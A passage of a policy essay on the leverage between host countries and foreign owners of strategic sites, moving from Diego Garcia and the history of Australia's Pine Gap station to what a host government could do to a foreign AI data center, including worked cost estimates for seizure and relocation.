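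The British-American agreement expires in 2036, which Walker considers a possible advantage for Mauritius. Britain and the United States will need a new arrangement by then, and Mauritius can argue that any arrangement made without its consent is unlawful. But the Americans are unlikely to leave just because the agreement has expired, especially now that Iranian missiles have made their bases in the Gulf less safe. Mauritius may also find it hard to wait. Its government and the International Monetary Fund had been counting on the rent to help reduce the country's debt, and Britain has so far paid none of it.

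## Asking for a share of the output instead of rent: Pine Gap

Australia hosts Pine Gap, an intelligence station that the United States built in the desert about 20 kilometers from Alice Springs. In return, Australia gets a share of the intelligence and a role in running the station, rather than rent. Under the Chagos treaty, by contrast, Mauritius would earn rent from Diego Garcia but get nothing that the base produces.

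The air-base example shows why a host might prefer a share of the output to rent. The owner paid 100 a year and would have paid 160, and hosting cost the host 40, so each side gained 60. Suppose the base also produces intelligence worth 150 a year to the host, and sharing it costs the owner only 20 in extra security and the risk of leaks. If the owner shares the intelligence instead of paying rent, the host gains 110 a year and the owner gains 140. Both do better than under rent because the owner still has the intelligence after giving the host a copy. But if the intelligence were worth only 60 to the host, the host would gain just 20 and should take the rent, which gains it 60.

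### What Pine Gap listens to

Pine Gap controls American satellites that intercept radio signals, and its staff process and analyze what the satellites pick up. Ball, Robinson and Tanter (2015), in *The SIGINT Satellites of Pine Gap*, count nine of these satellites over 45 years. Each one orbits about 36,000 kilometers above the equator, matching the Earth's rotation, so it stays over the same region and can intercept signals from it all day.

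*An Agreement to extend the period of operation of the Joint Defence* (1999), a report by the Australian parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Treaties, summarizes evidence about the signals from Desmond Ball, an Australian scholar who studied the station for decades. Missiles on test flights send back data on vibration, temperature and stage separation, which helps other countries work out what the missiles can do and whether they comply with arms control agreements. Radar signals reveal the position and range of air defenses. The satellites also pick up transmissions to communications satellites, and microwave links that carry military messages and long-distance telephone calls. Since 1999 the station has also provided early warning of missile launches.

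The location mattered because a ground station needs a clear line of sight to its satellites, and central Australia has one to satellites over much of Asia. It is also far enough inland that Soviet ships could not easily intercept the signals coming down. A 1962 White House paper, quoted in Pearls and Irritations' *Stress testing the US alliance*, had already called Australia a "uniquely desirable base" for work in the Southern Hemisphere.

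### The agreement of 1966

The two governments signed the agreement on 9 December 1966 and described the station as a center for space research. Australia provided the land and kept ownership, while the United States received rights of access and joint use. From December 1975, either government could end the agreement with one year's notice. A separate classified agreement covers how the two countries run the station and who may see the intelligence.

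Australia and the United States extended the main agreement in 1977, 1988 and 1998, and the 1988 version required three years' notice to end it. The longer notice period weakens any Australian threat to close the station because it gives the United States more time to build another one.

Ball, Robinson and Tanter's 2016 study for the Nautilus Institute, *Australia's participation in the Pine Gap enterprise*, found that the Australian officials who negotiated the detailed terms with the CIA asked for and got access to everything the station produced. In practice, Australians in the operations room were at first restricted in what they could do.

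Pearls and Irritations' *Whitlam and the White House* gives a bleaker account, in which Australia had no access to the intelligence and Arthur Tange, the head of the defense department, never told Prime Minister Gough Whitlam that the CIA was behind the station. The claim about access conflicts with research by Ball and his colleagues, who used Australian government archives. The claim about Whitlam could still be true, since a prime minister may not know what his officials receive. According to Declassified Australia's *THE MYTH OF A ‘JOINT’ PINE GAP* (2026), Whitlam also learned only afterwards that the United States had put the station on nuclear alert during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973.

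### Washington's alarm over Whitlam

In April 1974 Whitlam said that Australia would honor its agreements on existing foreign stations but did not favor extending them. John Menadue, who headed Whitlam's department, recalls in Pearls and Irritations' *The Dismissal, the role of the CIA, MI6 and Austral Americans* that the statement was deliberate and matched what Whitlam often told him about foreign bases. That June the governing Labor Party made Jim Cairns, an opponent of the American installations, deputy prime minister. President Nixon ordered a review of the whole relationship with Australia in the White House's *National Security Study Memorandum 204* (1974).

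The briefing papers for that review, in the National Security Council's *U.S. Policy Toward Australia* (1974), show that Washington took the one-year notice clause seriously. The Pentagon had begun studying where to move its installations. One option was to pressure Whitlam by cutting trade, military cooperation and the most sensitive intelligence. The council's staff instead backed a plan to ask him to let Pine Gap stay until 1978, and wanted to speed up work on alternatives.

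Whitlam had meanwhile told the American ambassador that he would not ask for any installation to be removed, but wanted Australians to have a larger part in operating them. The briefing papers included the question of whether making Pine Gap "more genuinely" a joint venture would reduce the political risk of keeping it there. So Australia's right to give notice had some bargaining value before Australia could use it, and a larger role for Australians was a small concession for the United States to consider.

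The historian James Curran found that officials rejected the pressure option because it might mean losing Pine Gap early, and one of them called the facility "damned near irreplaceable". Moving it would also have cost too much. By February 1975 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger thought the installations could stay as long as Whitlam was in charge, according to a record quoted in Pearls and Irritations' *Spooky fiddling*.

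The alarm returned that November, when Whitlam and the press were exposing CIA officers who had worked in Australia. In a message quoted by The Texas Observer (1991), Theodore Shackley, a senior CIA official, warned Australia's security service that the agencies' relationship might not continue if the problem wasn't solved. On 11 November the governor-general, John Kerr, dismissed Whitlam, saying he did so because the Senate was blocking the government's budget.

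Many people suspect that the CIA arranged Whitlam's dismissal to save Pine Gap. *U.K. security helped remove Whitlam*, a 1988 newspaper report, gives a version of this story that wrongly has the Pine Gap treaty days from expiring. Whitlam could not have given notice to end the treaty until December, and the station could then have stayed for another year.

Crikey describes a more specific allegation, reported by the journalist Brian Toohey, that the defense scientist John Farrands telephoned Kerr on 8 November, on Tange's behalf, to tell him about the CIA's message. Toohey said Farrands told him this in 1977. But according to The Texas Observer, the message reached Tange on 10 November, so either one date is wrong or Tange heard about the message before he saw it. Even if Farrands made the call, it would show what Kerr knew but not why he acted.

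American records also show that in June 1974 a State Department official advised against "spooky fiddling" in Australia, as Curran recounts in *What Washington really thought of Whitlam before the dismissal* (Pearls and Irritations). This was more than a year before the dismissal, and some later records remain closed. No document released so far proves that the CIA removed Whitlam.

Shackley's message is important for judging the bargain, even if it had nothing to do with the dismissal, because the United States was threatening to withhold the intelligence that Australia had accepted instead of rent.

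### Australians inside the station

By the end of the 1970s, Australians worked in every section of the operations room. Since 1980, according to Ball's evidence to the treaties committee, an Australian has chaired the group that meets every morning to decide what the antennas will monitor for the next 24 hours. In 1988 the two governments created the post of deputy chief for an Australian, though the chief is always an American.

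Ball and colleagues concluded that Australians had gained access to all of Pine Gap except the American cryptographic room. Australian officials think the station is much more of a joint operation than Menwith Hill, which does similar work in Britain. But most instructions about what to collect still come from the United States and follow its priorities.

Half the staff are Australian, as ministers often point out, but only about 50 of the roughly 420 Australians there in 2008 worked in operations. Some 320 worked for contractors and 50 were police guarding the site. Many of the staff who do no intelligence work cook, clean or look after the gardens. Declassified Australia puts the number of people doing the intelligence work, counting both nationalities, at 180, which would make the Australian government's share about 28 percent.

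Few elected Australians know much about Pine Gap. When the treaties committee reviewed the 1998 extension, two defense ministers in turn refused to let it visit the base, although a committee of the US Congress had visited twice in 1997. The Australian members complained of receiving "less information than can be found in a public library". A majority still supported the extension in principle, but four members wanted to postpone it until Parliament knew more.

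### What "full knowledge and concurrence" allows Australia to stop

Australian governments describe their control over Pine Gap as "full knowledge and concurrence". Christopher Pyne, then defense minister, set out the phrase's official meaning in *Ministerial Statement* (2019). Full knowledge means that Australia understands in detail every foreign capability on its soil, and concurrence means that it approves the presence and purpose of each one. The United States must consult Australia about any new purpose and report significant new equipment early enough for Australia to check that it fits the agreed purposes.

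Pyne also said that Australia does not approve each task. Suppose the station collects intelligence on a country's air defenses, and the United States uses it to bomb that country in a war that Australia opposes. If collecting such intelligence is an agreed purpose, the rule gives Australia no veto over its use in the bombing. Australia could complain privately, or withdraw its agreement to that kind of collection or to the whole station.

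Outsiders cannot easily check how well the rule works. The Strategist's *The US–Australian joint facilities and the invention of General Knowledge* points out that ministers were already claiming to be fully informed before the Hawke government took office in 1983, a period that includes the 1973 alert. The journalist Peter Cronau, writing in Declassified Australia, cites a leaked US National Security Agency document that uses "compliance" where Australian ministers say "concurrence", and takes this to mean that Washington expects obedience. One word is weak evidence for that, especially as the same sentence states that the station will not operate for any purpose without the Australian government's full knowledge.

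### Whether the intelligence is worth the risk

The best testimony in favor of the bargain came from Ball, because he had strongly criticized other American facilities in Australia. He told the 1999 inquiry that Pine Gap's intelligence was highly valuable, that Australia could not get it any other way, and that refusing the extension would be "a very unfortunate decision". Paul Dibb, who had overseen the station as a defense official, agreed. Pyne adds that hosting the station is part of Australia's contribution to the alliance, which also gives the country advanced weapons and the protection of American nuclear forces.

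Australia may have access to all the intelligence, but Ball also argued, according to Australian Book Review, that most of it serves American strategic interests and is irrelevant to Australia. The collection is so large that a small part of it could still be worth more to Australia than any likely rent. Nobody outside the two governments can put a figure on its value.

Critics worry most about what the United States does with the rest. The Guardian reported that when American aircraft bombed three Iranian sites in June 2025, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the mission "unilateral" but refused to say whether Pine Gap was involved. In October 2026, during the current war, The New Daily's *The spy base we’re not supposed to know about is getting bigger* (2026) reported that defense experts thought the station was probably supporting American strikes on Iran. The government again declined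 to say whether it was.

In September 2026 a court in Alice Springs received a report by Richard Tanter, one of Ball's co-authors, on the station's role in Israel's war in Gaza. Pillarisetty (2026), in *Pine Gap linked to Israel’s atrocities, NT court told*, reports that Tanter concluded Pine Gap was "likely" helping Israeli forces, because American agencies can pass its intelligence to Israel under existing agreements. The report supported two protesters who had already pleaded guilty to blocking the road to the base, so the court did not have to decide whether Tanter was right. His argument still identifies a weakness in Australia's position, which is that Australia consents to what the station is for, but the United States may then share the intelligence with a country that Australia never agreed to help.

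The station could also draw an attack. Dibb has written that it would be by far China's "most important and time-urgent nuclear target" in Australia, and his view carries extra weight because he supported keeping the station. Pyne argues that its early warnings make a surprise missile attack less likely. Both could be right, because the station could make nuclear war less likely but also make Australia a more likely target if one began.

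The people nearby bear much of this risk, though some also have jobs at the base. In July 2026 between 300 and 500 people marched to its gate, reportedly the largest protest there since 1987, according to NITV's *Hundreds march on Pine Gap military base, led by Arrernte Traditional Custodians* (2026). The Arrernte family leading the march demanded the station's closure and the return of land they say the government gave away without their elders' permission.

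### When a share is worth more than rent

A share of the output suits a host that needs the product and cannot buy or make it elsewhere, provided that the owner gives up little by sharing it. The host also needs people who can use the output. Australia had its own intelligence agencies, but a country without any would probably do better with cash. Having its own staff inside the site also helps the host, because withheld intelligence is harder to detect than unpaid rent. Finally, the host needs some influence over what the site produces, or it may receive intelligence it doesn't want.

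Such a bargain makes both sides more reluctant to end it. In the air-base example, each side would lose 60 a year by ending the arrangement if the owner paid rent. If the owner shared intelligence instead, the owner would lose 140 and the host 110, so the host's threat to leave looks stronger but is harder to carry out. A host can also replace lost rent by borrowing or raising taxes, but if Ball was right, Australia could not replace Pine Gap's intelligence at any price.

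The owner can also threaten to reduce the host's share without closing the site, as Shackley did in his message. Australia has no equally mild formal response, because it does not approve individual tasks. Turkey could shut American listening posts in 1975 partly because they did little for its own defense, but an Australian government that closed Pine Gap over one bombing campaign would lose the intelligence it had accepted in place of rent.

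## What a host government could do to a foreign AI data center

A host government could close a foreign AI data center but might be unable to run it. The government can reach the building, the power supply and the local staff, but the owner may control the software, the encryption keys and the supply of new chips from abroad. Similarly, Australia could close Pine Gap, but it could not run the station without the Americans, who control the satellites.

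A hypothetical data center makes the host's options easier to compare. It uses 100 megawatts of electricity and holds $2.5 billion of chips and other computing equipment. The owner replaces the equipment every five years, which costs about $500 million a year. The host collects $100 million a year in taxes and fees.

### Who has legal authority

Under the territorial principle, a government may regulate what happens on its territory, so the host state has authority over every data center inside its borders. Under the nationality principle, a government may also regulate its own companies wherever they operate, so the home state has authority over data centers its companies run abroad.

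The jurisdictions of a company's home country and the country storing its data came into conflict in 2013, when an American judge ordered Microsoft to hand over emails stored in Ireland. Microsoft fought the order as far as the Supreme Court. Congress ended the case in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to produce data they control even if they store it abroad. China has also passed laws that cover data its companies hold abroad.

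Among the 775 projects outside the United States that Richardson and colleagues studied, foreign companies operated about 53 percent of the investment by value and domestic companies only 11 percent, with the rest unidentified. To estimate how much of the world's computing capacity American law might reach, they took the 54 percent located in the United States and added the 48 percent of foreign investment that American companies operate:

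54 + 0.48 × 46 = 76 percent

This is a rough figure, because it treats investment as a measure of computing capacity.

A host government's legal authority over a data center doesn't guarantee control of it. The host's police can enter the building, but a court in the company's home state can order its headquarters to delete files or lock out the local staff. A company that receives contradictory orders will probably obey the government that can hurt it more, which for Amazon or Microsoft is usually the American one.

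### Permits, power and taxes

Delaying permits is the mildest thing a host can do. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks at 12 percent of the projects, most often because of politics and regulation in the host country or shortages of money, energy, skilled people or chips. The share was 30 percent in Malaysia, 27 percent in Ireland and 25 percent in the Netherlands, where environmental rules were a recurring obstacle. Governments can hold up a data center, but these figures don't show that any did so to win a concession. An owner that hasn't built yet can also go elsewhere, so a delay hurts more when the owner wants to expand a site it already relies on.

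Cutting the power works much faster, and nobody has to enter the building. Backup generators usually have enough fuel for a few days at most. The owner loses the site's output but keeps its software and its other copies of the model weights. The shutoff also ends the host's fees and alarms other foreign investors.

Raising the price of power may be more useful. Marks's *The Landlord Question* gives the Saudi electricity tariff for cloud computing as 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with an average of about 9 cents for American industry. The hypothetical site uses up to 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so raising the Saudi price to the American level would cost its owner about $37 million a year. The owner might well pay, since that is only about 7 percent of what it spends on equipment.

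The same arithmetic suggests that cheap power attracts AI companies less than Gulf governments hope. Marks cites a Saudi research center's estimate that the kingdom's low electricity tariffs cut the lifetime cost of a data center by 30 percent. In this example, the tariffs cut the cost of equipment and power by about 6 percent. The higher estimate may fit data centers with cheaper equipment.

A host government could tax the data center's profits, but this might raise little money, because the company can pay its local subsidiary a fixed fee for running the machines and record most of its profit elsewhere. A charge on each megawatt is harder to avoid. But the company's home state may retaliate. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, just before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

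### Access to data and limits on use

A host government can order the operator to hand over data, but the owner normally encrypts stored data and can keep the keys abroad. Police who seized the disks could not read the files without those keys. They could threaten local staff, as Myanmar's army could threaten Telenor's employees, but local technicians may not have the keys.

Model weights would be more valuable to a host government than most customer data. With some warning, the owner can delete the copy at the site and lose little, because it has other copies. A surprise raid is more dangerous because a running model's weights are in the machines' memory. Some newer chips can make theft harder by keeping data encrypted while they work on it, a technique called confidential computing. But people who hold the hardware for months have more ways to attack it. Marks points out that nobody has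 settled whose law governs the weights of an American model trained in Saudi Arabia, or whether Riyadh could block an American demand for information about the model.

A host might also forbid certain uses, as Sri Lanka forbade military activity at the port of Hambantota. Such a ban would be harder to enforce at a data center than at a port, where the government can see a warship. From outside a data center, a government can measure electricity use and encrypted traffic, but these don't reveal whether the machines are doing military or civilian work. It would have to trust the owner's reports or get its own people inside, as Australia did at Pine Gap.

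### Digital embassies

Some hosts offer to give up part of their authority to attract customers. In a digital embassy arrangement, data stored in the host country remain subject to another country's law, much as a foreign embassy is off limits to the local police. Estonia has kept backup copies of government records in Luxembourg on these terms since the late 2010s. According to CSIS, the Emirati and Saudi proposals would let foreign companies, as well as governments, control their data and systems under their own national laws.

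The host may lose less leverage from this than it seems. It would give up powers to order access to data and police their use, which it would struggle to enforce anyway, but it could still control the land and electricity unless the agreement covered those too. As with a long lease, the promise is also reliable only while the host has reasons to keep it. In 2025, when the Gulf deals were new, Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* left open whether American officials had adopted the idea and whether local partners would accept it.

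### Trusteeship and the ownership of the site

Germany could keep Rosneft's refineries running under a trusteeship because the staff and equipment were on site. A trustee might not be able to do the same with a cloud company's data center, because engineers abroad may run the software that assigns work to the machines and checks who is allowed to use them. Those engineers could cancel the trustee's access within minutes.

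The trustee could hire other engineers, as Egypt hired other pilots for the Suez Canal. Egypt's new pilots guided the same ships through the same channel, but the new engineers would have to install different software and find new customers. Without the original software and customers, the site would be incomplete, as Nexperia was without its Chinese packaging plant.

How much a trusteeship or seizure yields depends on who owns the chips and who runs them:

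| Who runs the site | What the host would gain by taking it | What the foreign companies would keep |
|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company that owns the building and chips | The building and idle machines | Software, customers, keys and other copies of the weights |
| A local landlord renting halls to foreign tenants | The rent and direct control of power and cooling | Legal title to the chips, and everything they run from abroad |
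| A state-owned operator with its own chips | Almost nothing new, except any tenants' machines | Their own models and customers, and the supply of new chips |

If a state-owned company operates the data center, the host government doesn't need to appoint a trustee, and the company already employs people who can run the site. This arrangement was uncommon in 2024, when Richardson and colleagues collected their data. Domestic operators, public or private, ran projects that made up 19 percent of AI investment by value, and American companies had some role in projects that made up 93 percent. Gulf projects have probably raised the domestic share since then.

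The Emirates were to receive up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with one fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies at the planned Abu Dhabi campus. According to Just Security, if G42 owned the whole cluster and the American companies only rented their part, the US government might especially fear that the Emirates would take over all the chips.

American export rules can also push a host toward one of these patterns. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. However, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sales to qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt. The exemption favors American cloud companies, whose sites would be the hardest for a host to use after a seizure.

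### What seized chips are worth

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares the sale of "sovereign AI" to governments with the old oil concessions, but acknowledges a major difference. Oil companies came for a resource the host already had, while AI companies present themselves as bringing the resource with them. Unlike a government that nationalized its oil, one that seizes a data center is left with machines that lose value every year.

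Suppose the new machines at the invented site could earn $1,000 million in their first year if someone rented them out. Rental prices then fall by a quarter each year as better chips appear, and power, staff and repairs cost $150 million a year. These are the host's total earnings after running costs, in millions of dollars, until the machines no longer pay for themselves:

| What happens after the seizure | Total earnings |
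|---|---|
| The host rents out new machines at the full price | 2,420 |
| It can charge only half the price | 775 |
| It can charge half, and needs a year to get the machines running | 425 |
| It gets the full price, but the machines were three years old | 550 |

If the host left the owner alone, it would collect $1 billion in taxes and fees over ten years. So seizure pays only if the machines are fairly new and the host finds customers who will pay close to full price. Many foreign companies would refuse to rent the machines, if only for legal reasons. A tribunal might also order compensation close to the $2.5 billion the equipment cost, which would wipe out the gain even in the best case.

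The host could use the machines without the owner's models by downloading open-source ones. CSIS notes that China leads in open-source AI models. Repairs would become harder over time, because the host would have to take spare parts from broken machines or find unofficial suppliers. Amazon and Google also use some chips they designed themselves, which would be hard for outsiders to run without the companies' help. After a few years, the host would need newer chips. In the study by Richardson and colleagues, every AI project whose chips were known used American designs.

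### Locating and disabling chips from afar

Whether the manufacturer can turn off a seized chip matters a good deal. As of December 2026, Nvidia says it cannot. In 2025 it announced software that lets data center operators monitor their chips. According to Vietnam Star, the company told CNBC that neither it nor anyone else could use the software to disable them. "There is no kill switch," Nvidia said. In August 2025, it had argued that any secret way into a chip is a dangerous vulnerability, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

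If a host government seizes a data center, the cloud company can still lock the site's users out of the company's software and erase the files stored there. This stops the service, but the government still has working chips.

Locating a chip is easier. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes how the monitoring software estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers. Signals travel about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a thousandth of a second, so a chip whose answer arrives within that time is at most 100 kilometers away, since the signal has to go there and back. Someone could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make the signal travel faster. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites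 an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

The software was optional at first. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it, but gave no starting date. The requirement is meant to let the Commerce Department audit where the chips are.

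Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require some way of checking whether exported chips have been diverted, such as location signals or periodic inspections. The chip industry's main association called such requirements "potentially infeasible". But a congressman who supports the bill says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

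Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill. The act is not yet law. It would not require chips to have a remote kill switch, according to the text quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*.

Location checks are meant to catch smugglers. They would do little against a government that seized a data center and left the chips in place, because the owner would already know where the chips were.

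### Gulf hosts as landlords

Marks thinks Saudi Arabia could benefit from being a landlord to AI companies. The kingdom would own the building, supply the power and write the lease, while the tenant would bring the chips, models and customers. He argues that a landlord has more leverage over its tenants than an oil exporter has over its buyers, because a tenant whose data and customers depend on the site cannot change suppliers as easily as an oil buyer can.

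Marks's own evidence weakens this argument. He describes inference as price-sensitive and movable, and says that training commits customers for longer. But the leading American AI companies have already committed most of their training through 2027 to other suppliers. The Saudi contracts so far are mostly for inference, so the kingdom is mainly attracting customers that can leave.

Just Security's 2025 analysis is about how leverage will shift after the chips arrive. Before delivery, Washington can refuse export licenses. After delivery, the hosts could freeze their payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips, while Washington could withhold later shipments. This resembles the obsolescing bargain, except that a mine keeps producing for decades and these machines need replacing within a few years. Each delivery strengthens the host's position, which then weakens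 somewhat as the chips age.

The United States lifted its restrictions on AI chip exports to the Emirates in July 2026, when only a "first batch" of chips had reached G42, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Washington thereby gave up much of its legal authority and its ability to see how the Emirates would use the chips, and it was unclear what it got in return. Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become an American company, mostly owned by American investors. If that happens, American law would apply to G42 because of its nationality, even though its data centers would still be in Abu Dhabi.

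### A host that changes sides

The skeptics' case is weakest when a host has working chips, its own engineers and a rival power, such as China, that wants to use the chips. Just Security cited reports in 2025 that Huawei's main manufacturer would make about 400,000 AI chips that year, all less advanced than Nvidia's latest. The Emirates' planned quota was 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, so a host with just one year's quota could have offered China more computing power than all of that projected output. The comparison shows why Washington worries, although the Emirates never received that many chips and Chinese production has probably grown since.

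The host wouldn't need to ship anything, because Chinese companies could use the machines over the internet. China could also send engineers, and its companies already know how to use Nvidia chips. Most importantly, the host would have customers. If China paid double the normal rental price for the machines at the hypothetical site, the host would earn about $5.35 billion in five years, compared with $500 million in taxes and fees. The host would profit from carrying out its threat, so the owner has reason to take it seriously.

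The United States has also tried to prevent a less visible version of the same move, in which the host keeps its American suppliers but rents computing power to Chinese companies, which Marks considers the most natural customers for spare Gulf capacity. The November rule requires an American license to use advanced chips in a data center anywhere in the world if the site provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, so the rule would apply even to a small site. It also covers chips already abroad if their use changes, including chips that have passed to a new holder. On paper, a government that seized a data center would need Washington's permission to let Chinese companies use it.

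A government that had gone that far would be unlikely to apply for a license. Under the rule, data centers that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get one or "face future export restrictions", a penalty that matters only to a host that wants more American chips. The United States could also impose financial sanctions or withdraw its military protection. The Emirates is under attack from Iran, and losing that protection would hurt it far more than any data center's earnings could help. A host that relied less on Washington would have less to fear, but Washington would also be less likely to let it have hundreds of thousands of chips.

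## How soon the owner could move the computing elsewhere, with a worked estimate

A company that loses a data center has to restore service to its customers and replace the lost capacity. It can restore service within hours or days if it has idle machines at another site. Replacing the capacity requires another building with power and chips, which usually takes years.

### Which work can move

Copying an AI model is quick. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, or 16,000 gigabits. A connection that carries 100 gigabits a second can move it in under three minutes:

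16,000 / 100 = 160 seconds

Owners normally keep copies at several sites, so the limit is whether the machines elsewhere have enough spare capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that AI chips are busy about 70 percent of the time. If an owner loses one gigawatt and has ten elsewhere, it can do the same work by running the remaining machines at 77 percent. An owner with only two gigawatts elsewhere would fall short even at 100 percent. In practice owners reach the limit sooner, because many users are active at the same hours. The share of an owner's capacity located in the host state therefore matters a good deal, and a small cloud company may be more exposed than Google.

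Some work has to stay near its users or inside a country whose law requires it. Much of that work serves the host's own banks, hospitals and ministries, so a host that closed the site would cut them off.

Large training runs are the hardest to move. The developer regularly saves the state of a run, so a sudden stop may lose only hours of progress if a copy exists elsewhere. But continuing the run takes another cluster of similar size. Idle machines scattered across many places would not work well, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. Some developers can spread a run over several linked sites, so they depend less on any one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a site does training while its chips are new and later shifts to inference, so leaving would be hardest for the owner in the first year or two.

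### Three Amazon data centers in March 2026

The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's cloud business, AWS, showed how quickly ordinary computing can move. On 1 March, drones hit two data centers in the Emirates directly, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. The strikes caused structural damage and cut the power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused more damage, according to an AWS statement quoted by Fortune (2026).

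AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate data centers that back each other up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the Emirati region's three zones at once, which defeated the usual backup plans. Customers who had spread their work across zones but not across countries lacked adequate backup.

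Many AWS customers were back online within days. Careem, a ride and delivery app, moved to other regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). The delivery service Talabat and the trading app Sarwa also recovered quickly. The news site EnterpriseAM moved to another AWS region, according to its article *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon*. It restored missing data by hand from copies on its own computers because AWS still could not reliably retrieve files stored before the strikes.

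Banks also had a legal problem, since the Emirates usually requires them to keep customer data in the country. Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) reported that within ten days the central bank had let some of them move data abroad temporarily. Unlock Blockchain reports that the central bank approved backup sites abroad case by case and did not change its policy permanently. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app was down for 48 hours, though the bank never said whether AWS was the cause, according to The National (2026).

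So data law kept this work in the country only as long as the regulator insisted, and in March the regulator wanted the banks to keep running. A host government that had itself closed the data center could refuse permission to move the work abroad, but that would hurt its own banks.

Repairing the buildings took far longer than moving the customers elsewhere. Further strikes followed in late March and early April, and an internal memo seen by Kantrowitz (2026) described two zones as "hard down". At the end of April, AWS expected repairs to take several more months. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in mid-September AWS gave up on restoring data held only in one Emirati zone or only in Bahrain. AWS said that most customers had by then re-established themselves in other regions, and that it was still replacing damaged equipment.

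This is good evidence for websites, apps and banking, but weaker for AI. The businesses known to have moved needed ordinary servers, which AWS has in large numbers around the world. Even so, CIO Insider's *AWS and Microsoft Azure to Transfer Workloads to India and Singapore* (2026) reports that cloud companies were urgently looking for capacity in four Indian cities that month. A gigawatt of AI chips would need far more capacity, of a scarcer kind.

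### How long a new site takes

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long a large operator needs to get from project approval to running chips at a 100-megawatt site. Their figures are rough medians and leave out the time spent finding land and getting permission to use it.

| Country | Months to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (before the war) | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
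| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

They allow another twelve months for the site to reach full capacity. Projects vary widely in how long they take. OpenAI had power for the first 147 megawatts at Abilene in thirteen months, while the American company Colt started operating a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

Electricity supply causes most of the delay. In North America, large transformers take more than two years to arrive on average, and sometimes five. An owner can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating its own electricity, but large gas turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. Smaller generators arrive sooner but cost more to run.

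Chips usually arrive at the end of construction. An owner that has lost a site could fill the new building with chips it had ordered for another site, though that would delay the other site. If the host lets the owner remove the old machines, it can ship those to the new building too.

### Why short-lived chips favor the owner

The obsolescing bargain is weaker at a data center because most of the investment wears out within a few years. A one-gigawatt campus, ten times the size of the earlier 100-megawatt example, would have $25 billion of computing equipment. If that is 80 percent of the total cost, the building, power and cooling cost about $6 billion. If chips are replaced every four years, as in the Carnegie model, the equipment loses roughly $6.25 billion in value each year.

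If the host doubles its charges the day after the chips arrive, the owner has about $31 billion at stake. If the owner then buys no more chips, after four years it has only the building left to lose. To keep its bargaining power, the host therefore needs the owner to choose the same site again every few years, and raising charges gives the owner a reason to go elsewhere.

The building's power connection can still make it hard for the owner to leave if nobody can get one like it elsewhere. In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht accepts that chips deteriorate and need replacing, but thinks a country that can get new chips running quickly and cheaply has a more lasting advantage. He also suggests a host could use its current computing power to negotiate better terms for its next chips.

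### How large a share a host would need

A major oil power in the 2010s controlled around 5 percent of world oil production, and Leicht takes this as a rough guide to the share of computing power a country would need for similar influence. The threshold might be higher because countries that host data centers have no equivalent of OPEC through which to coordinate, or lower because a cut in computing would do harm immediately.

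In 2025 he thought the Emirates could reach perhaps 5 to 10 percent if everything went well, equivalent to about two million Nvidia H100 chips through 2026 and up to 20 million in the 2030s. He expected the EU's and France's planned sites together to make up perhaps 2 percent in early 2027.

The Emirates has built much less than Leicht's best case. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the start of construction on the first gigawatt. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that by early December 2026 builders had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. The buildings were entering commissioning, so they were not yet in normal use. The Abilene site ran about 100,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, on slightly more than 200 megawatts. At that ratio, the two buildings could hold the equivalent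 of about 250,000 H100s, an eighth of Leicht's figure. They would add only about 1 percent to the 20.4 gigawatts at the large sites Epoch AI tracks.

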